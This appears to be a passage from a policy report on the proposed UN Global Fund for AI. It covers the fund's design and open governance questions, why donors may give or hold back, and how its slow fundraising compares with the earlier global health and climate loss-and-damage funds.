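Germany's international aid agency trains officials in AI policy with a five-part course. According to Guterres, more than 87 per cent of the course's graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is weak evidence that the course works, since it takes a whole government to implement a strategy, and countries that sent officials may already have been preparing one. He also did not compare these countries with those that did not take part.

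This part of the plan has made the most progress, through the UN-backed network of national AI centres. The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, whose AI governance centre represents China. Members from countries including Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany and India signed a cooperation framework. They plan to develop shared courses and widen access to open computing and data.

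The university reports that its centre helped set up the network with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries, and led the planning of an interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. It says the centre also made proposals for a list of resources that could be used to match gifts with requests. The university does not say how much computing time any member will provide. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat at the launch called for "more concrete and sustainable cooperation" and offered to help the network find partners.

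### How the experts' design differed

In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed a fund with an independent board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Guterres proposed a similar mix for the steering committee, but he explicitly included recipients, whom the advisory body had not listed separately from other governments, and did not reserve seats for companies.

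The experts wanted the fund to collect both cash and in-kind donations, and to pass some of each through the network of AI centres. Guterres moved the in-kind donations into a separate scheme. A cash fund is easier to audit because nobody has to decide what a donated course is worth. But the country in the example might have to ask the fund for salaries and another body for computing credits, and it could receive one without the other.

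They also gave more attention than Guterres to facilities that countries would share. One model was CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries use machines that few could afford alone. Another was commercial time-sharing, and their plan to charge users fees suggests they meant the facility to last. Guterres put more emphasis on a national centre in each country and wanted the fund to close eventually. His approach gives governments more control, but sharing would probably provide more computing power for the same money.

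The experts suggested that the fund get technical advice from the UN scientific panel on AI, which they were also proposing. That panel now exists, but Guterres wrote his financing report before the Assembly created it and gave it no role in reviewing projects. Its 40 members probably could not assess dozens of national proposals alongside their other work. They could still advise the fund on what to measure, which their brief on capacity building already covers in general terms.

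### What Guterres left undecided

The most basic open question is who would host the fund. UNDP's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office is an obvious candidate for administrator. Guterres also saw "opportunities for partnerships" with development banks on its governance and operation, which could mean anything from a seat on the committee to running the fund. Banks know how to finance infrastructure, but a bank would benefit if a grant went to a project it was also lending to and made its loan safer. Guterres proposed no rule for such conflicts of interest.

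He also did not say how many votes donors and recipients would have, or whether a larger contribution would buy more votes. Donors may refuse to pay if recipients can outvote them, and recipients may see a donor-controlled fund as ordinary foreign aid with a UN label. One solution would be to require a majority of both groups to approve each decision.

A recent vote suggests that governments would find it hard to agree on such rules. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the text, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against it. Some opponents objected mainly to procedure, and the article does not mention the fund. Still, many of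 the governments that could afford to finance a fund were in the minority. If the Assembly chose the fund's rules by a similar vote, few donors might want to support the resulting design.

Zambia abstained because developing countries had no guaranteed resources to participate meaningfully in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. Recipients on the steering committee could have the same problem, since they would need money for travel and advisers to argue with donors on equal terms.

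Guterres wanted the advisory group to work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", but he set no similar condition for the steering committee. He had suggested that technology platforms give the fund a share of their transactions, and those that did could join the committee as donors. At the higher of his two rates, one very large company could give $150 million a year, perhaps more than any government. It could then help to choose projects that bought its own cloud services. The fund could reduce this risk by excluding companies from decisions that affect their business and by requiring open competition for contracts.

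The fund would also need someone to decide which countries belong in tier 0. Guterres described the tiers in general terms, such as "minimal" expertise and "weak" infrastructure, without numerical limits or a list of countries. A government whose country was placed just above tier 0 would have a strong reason to contest the decision. A country that moved up to tier 1 halfway through a grant would need to know whether it could keep the rest of the money.

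## Why might donors give to a UN fund for AI, or hold back?

Supporters of the Global Fund for AI argue that private investors will not pay for basic AI capacity in the poorest countries and that separate aid programmes will miss some of those countries. Plausible reasons for donors to hold back include shrinking aid budgets, doubts about the UN and a preference for running their own programmes. But the searches found no donor that had explained why it had not given, so most of what follows about their motives is inference. The United States came closest to stating an objection. It rejects global governance of AI, but none of the American statements found in the searches mentions the fund.

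### The supporters' case

In his 2025 financing report, UN Secretary-General Guterres described companies' support for AI capacity in tier 0 countries, the least prepared, as "extremely low to non-existent". He argued that donors should not see the money as "an act of charity", because neglected regions would become new markets once they had computing power and skills. In New Delhi he called the $3 billion "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all", including the companies that build AI, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

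This may be true of the companies as a group, but it gives any one of them little reason to pay. If a cloud provider gave $100 million and ten countries became better customers as a result, its rivals could sell to those countries too. The provider would keep more of the benefit by spending the money on courses in its own software. The argument is stronger for governments and foundations, which don't need to recover what they give.

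Supporters also expect separate programmes to leave gaps. The UN's expert advisers concluded in 2024 that no global fund had the scale and mandate to pay for a minimum of AI capacity everywhere. Guterres said a year later that some donors had announced money without saying where it would come from. He thought the UN could reach countries that markets do not, because it already has staff there. That is an advantage on a small island where no foundation works, although a UN country office may not employ anyone who can run a computing centre.

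Recipients would also get a say in how the fund spent its money. In its July statement, the South Centre warned that developing countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", some of them trained on those countries' own data. It wanted the global South to have an equal voice in AI policy. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue in Geneva had never joined an international discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She wanted any government that buys an AI model to be able to cut it off in an emergency.

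A seat on the fund's steering committee would meet only part of this demand. A recipient could argue for an open model that its own engineers can maintain instead of a subscription to a foreign one, but it would have no influence over how companies build their models. Mottley was also talking about rules and contracts, and she does not ask for the fund in the reports of her remarks. In January 2026 the G77, the developing countries' bloc, raised its members' lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills, according to a South Centre policy brief. This shows that they need money, but not that they would prefer to get it through this fund.

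### Would the fund duplicate others?

Guterres himself warned that donors' AI programmes could overlap and compete with one another. A new UN fund could make this worse, because the UN already has the Joint SDG Fund, which includes a window for digital projects, and the smaller Digital Cooperation Fund. Member states seem to have shared this concern, since the United Nations tracking page shows that they asked for options that would complement the existing funds.

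Supporters can reply that existing funds could not do this job under their present rules. The Digital Cooperation Fund prioritises work that needs international action "beyond national-level digital transformation efforts", which would seem to exclude equipping a national AI centre. Its steering committee has agreed to let organisations outside the UN join projects, but they must bring their own resources, receive no money from the UN bodies involved and take no part in decisions. A ministry in a tier 0 country has few resources to bring. The expert advisers also found that the Joint SDG Fund had limited expertise in AI.

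Governments could change these rules, probably faster than they could set up a new fund, so the objection is stronger against a separate institution than against a new funding window in an existing one. It also matters more for training, where Microsoft and the ITU already offer courses, than for computing power in the poorest countries, where a new fund would duplicate little.

### UN overheads and finances

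The searches found no donor or critic who had attacked the fund's likely running costs. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports the nearest remark, from a speech at the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would keep AI from improving people's lives, but he was talking about governing AI, not administering aid.

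Donors can estimate the overheads from the UN's usual charges. The administrator of a multi-partner trust fund normally takes 1 per cent of each contribution, and the UN agencies that carry out the projects add 7 per cent for indirect costs. On $3 billion, the administrator would receive $30 million and the agencies almost $200 million if they handled every project. Paying governments directly would avoid most of the agencies' charge, but not the cost of checking the accounts.

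Guterres replied that pooling money reduces overheads. But pooling would save little for a foundation that already has partners in a country and could extend their grants.

The UN's finances may worry donors more. Guterres warned governments in January 2026 that unpaid dues could lead to the organisation's financial collapse. The $3 billion he was seeking for AI was almost as much as the regular budget of about $3.45 billion that the General Assembly had approved for the year. A trust fund keeps its money separate, so the UN could not use a gift for AI to cover a shortfall in that budget. Even so, a government that sees the UN cutting staff may doubt that it can run a large new programme well. The searches found no government that has given this as its reason.

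### Falling aid budgets

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected in 2025 that foreign aid would fall by 9 to 17 per cent that year, after a 9 per cent fall in 2024. The United States closed its main aid agency. The United Kingdom announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, but it has not said that this cut kept it from supporting the AI fund.

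Even a fund with a long record has struggled to raise money in these conditions. The health fund asked for $18 billion in its latest round and raised $11.9 billion, according to Ibrahim's *The Global Fund at a Crossroads*. Ibrahim blames aid cuts and a change of approach by the fund's largest donor, among other pressures. The fund expects slightly more than 50 national programmes against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria to stop receiving its support by the end of 2029. A minister who gave $25 million to an untested AI fund would have to explain why the money should not pay for medicines instead.

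Guterres argued in the financing report that cutting investment in AI now would be "short-sighted" because the technology will shape economies for decades. He also hoped to raise money outside aid budgets, for example from technology platforms. But until a platform agrees to pay, the fund would mostly compete for the same shrinking aid budgets.

To reach its target in four years, the fund would need $750 million a year, only about 0.4 per cent of world aid even after the projected fall. Governments could afford this if they thought it more urgent than something else they pay for. The cuts make that choice harder, especially when the alternative is a programme that already keeps people alive.

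### Electricity and internet access first?

Donors might hold back if they think people in poor countries need electricity before AI. This concern arises from what the fund's supporters say about those countries. Guterres said in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline, Global Issues reported. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and $3 billion would come to about $5 for each of them. The searches found no government that opposed the fund for this reason.

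Infrastructure such as data centres could quickly use up the money. In Asia and the Pacific, a data centre costs at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt of capacity to build, according to industry estimates in the South Centre brief. Building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average, and maintenance can cost 15 to 25 per cent more in hot climates than in temperate ones. If a country received an equal share of $33 million, building one megawatt of capacity at the Asian price would use about a sixth of it, not including the cost of electricity.

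The brief gives its writers' own views, not those of the South Centre's member states. It treats these costs as a reason to create the fund, which it says could play "a key role" in meeting them. But $3 billion is too little for that. If the fund tried to build data centres in dozens of countries, it would have hardly anything left to train people to use them.

A better reply is that countries can work on both at once. Development banks already lend for power lines and broadband, which take years to build. Meanwhile, a university can train engineers and record speech in local languages, and a farming service can reach people on phones they already own. The objection is therefore a good reason to delay hardware purchases, but not training or data collection.

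### Control over the money

A donor that runs its own programme chooses the countries, partners and suppliers, and gets the credit if the programme works. In the UN fund, it would share these decisions with other donors, UN bodies and recipients. The searches found no donor that has cited this as its reason for staying out. But several donors' actions show that they value control, and some donors want their own companies to benefit. The UAE's export office, for instance, wants Emirati businesses to carry out the projects it finances.

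The United States has a similar aim. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to seek what Washington calls "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. A government that wants other countries to buy from its companies has little reason to pay into a fund that might buy from those companies' rivals.

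Guterres may have made it easier for such donors to stay out of the fund by proposing a coordination platform, through which they could share information with the UN while keeping full control of their money. A donor that wants to look cooperative could join the platform without contributing to the fund.

The fund would have to offer these donors something they could not easily get alone. The most obvious benefit is reach, since a medium-sized government could contribute $25 million and support work in 40 countries without hiring staff in any of them. The UN could also let donors reserve their gifts for a specific purpose, as it does with the funding windows in its existing digital fund. But if most of these donors chose health, the fund would still lack money for national strategies and computing power, which other donors already neglect.

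### The United States

American officials have repeatedly rejected global governance of AI since 2025. The United States strongly opposed it in the Security Council in September 2025, a day before the UN launched its dialogue on AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) reported that Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

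On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions. Guterres appealed for the $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February. The next day Kratsios told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to working with allies on certain threats to national security, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). On 23 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the NYU Center on International Cooperation reported.

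None of these remarks concerns the Global Fund for AI, and the searches found no American statement on it. The fund would not regulate anyone, and a government can oppose international rules for AI while still paying to train engineers abroad.

American officials might still see the fund as a form of governance. The UN's expert advisers hoped that a fund would encourage "common templates for interoperable governance", meaning national AI rules that work together. Guterres expected countries with basic AI capacity to help write international norms and standards. The Trump administration could easily object to both aims, and might prefer to promote American technology directly. A narrower fund that helped countries respond to cyberattacks would fit better with the cooperation Helberg described, but he did not offer to pay for one.

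### China

China's vice foreign minister backed a central role for the UN in AI governance in September 2025, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A year later, when the United States rejected international controls in the Security Council, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

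The Chinese government has also made AI capacity building a theme of its diplomacy. It drafted the resolution on this that the General Assembly adopted in July 2024, and later worked with Zambia to form a group of interested governments at the UN. Its centre in Shanghai helped set up the UN-backed network for exchanging expertise.

Yet China has made no pledge, and the searches found no Chinese statement for or against the fund, even after Guterres asked for support for it in Shanghai. China calls itself a developing country and tends to argue that richer countries should pay for international aid, which may partly explain why it has not pledged.

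China could also contribute through its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. China would probably have more influence there than on a UN steering committee with many donors. It could contribute to both, but an official choosing between them would have a reason to prefer the Chinese organization.

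The rivalry could affect other donors too. Brookings, an American think tank, saw a widening divide between the United States and China at the AI summits of summer 2026. If China became the fund's main donor, some American allies might hesitate to join. But a European government might see a UN fund as a way to help countries that don't want to depend on either power.

### How quickly did earlier funds raise money?

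Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for a global fund against AIDS and other diseases on 26 April 2001, at a summit of African leaders in Nigeria. The United States made the first government pledge, of $200 million, 15 days later. In July the G8, a group of leading industrial countries, put its members' commitments at $1.3 billion, far below the $7 billion to $10 billion a year that Annan thought the fight against AIDS required. Governments and other founders set up the health fund as a Swiss foundation in January 2002, and its board approved the first grants that April.

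The climate loss and damage fund took much longer. It is meant to help developing countries recover from harm such as storm damage and rising seas. Small island states had sought money for this since 1991, and developing countries proposed a dedicated facility at the UN climate talks in November 2021. Governments agreed to create a fund a year later. The first pledges came on 30 November 2023, when governments adopted the fund's rules and the United Arab Emirates and Germany promised $100 million each. The Philippines, which hosts the board, gave the fund legal personality in August 2024. The fund invited its first applications in November 2025 and planned to approve projects in mid-2026. We could not confirm whether it did.

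| | Health fund | Loss and damage fund | Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | April 2001 | November 2021 | February 2026 |
| First pledge | After 15 days | After two years | None found after nine and a half months |
| Legal creation | After nine months | After one year in principle; board's legal personality after nearly three | None found |
| First grants approved | After one year | Planned for about four and a half years after the call | None |

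The AI fund is far behind the health fund. Whether it is also behind the climate loss and damage fund, which took 24 months to win its first pledge, depends on the starting date. The AI fund has had less than half that time since New Delhi, but 27 months since the expert advisers' recommendation in September 2024.

The health fund had advantages that the AI fund lacks. AIDS was killing millions of people a year, and the price of the drugs that could save them was falling fast, so donors could see what their money would buy. An American president was also willing to pledge first.

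The climate fund is a more encouraging precedent for Guterres, because its donors waited until governments had agreed on the rules and then pledged money the same day. Donors to the AI fund may likewise be waiting for his recommendations. But developing countries had campaigned together for the climate fund for decades, far more persistently than they have so far for the AI fund.

Donors to both earlier funds also chose to keep their money at the World Bank, which acts as trustee. If donors are holding back partly because they distrust UN administration, Guterres could propose the same arrangement for the AI fund.
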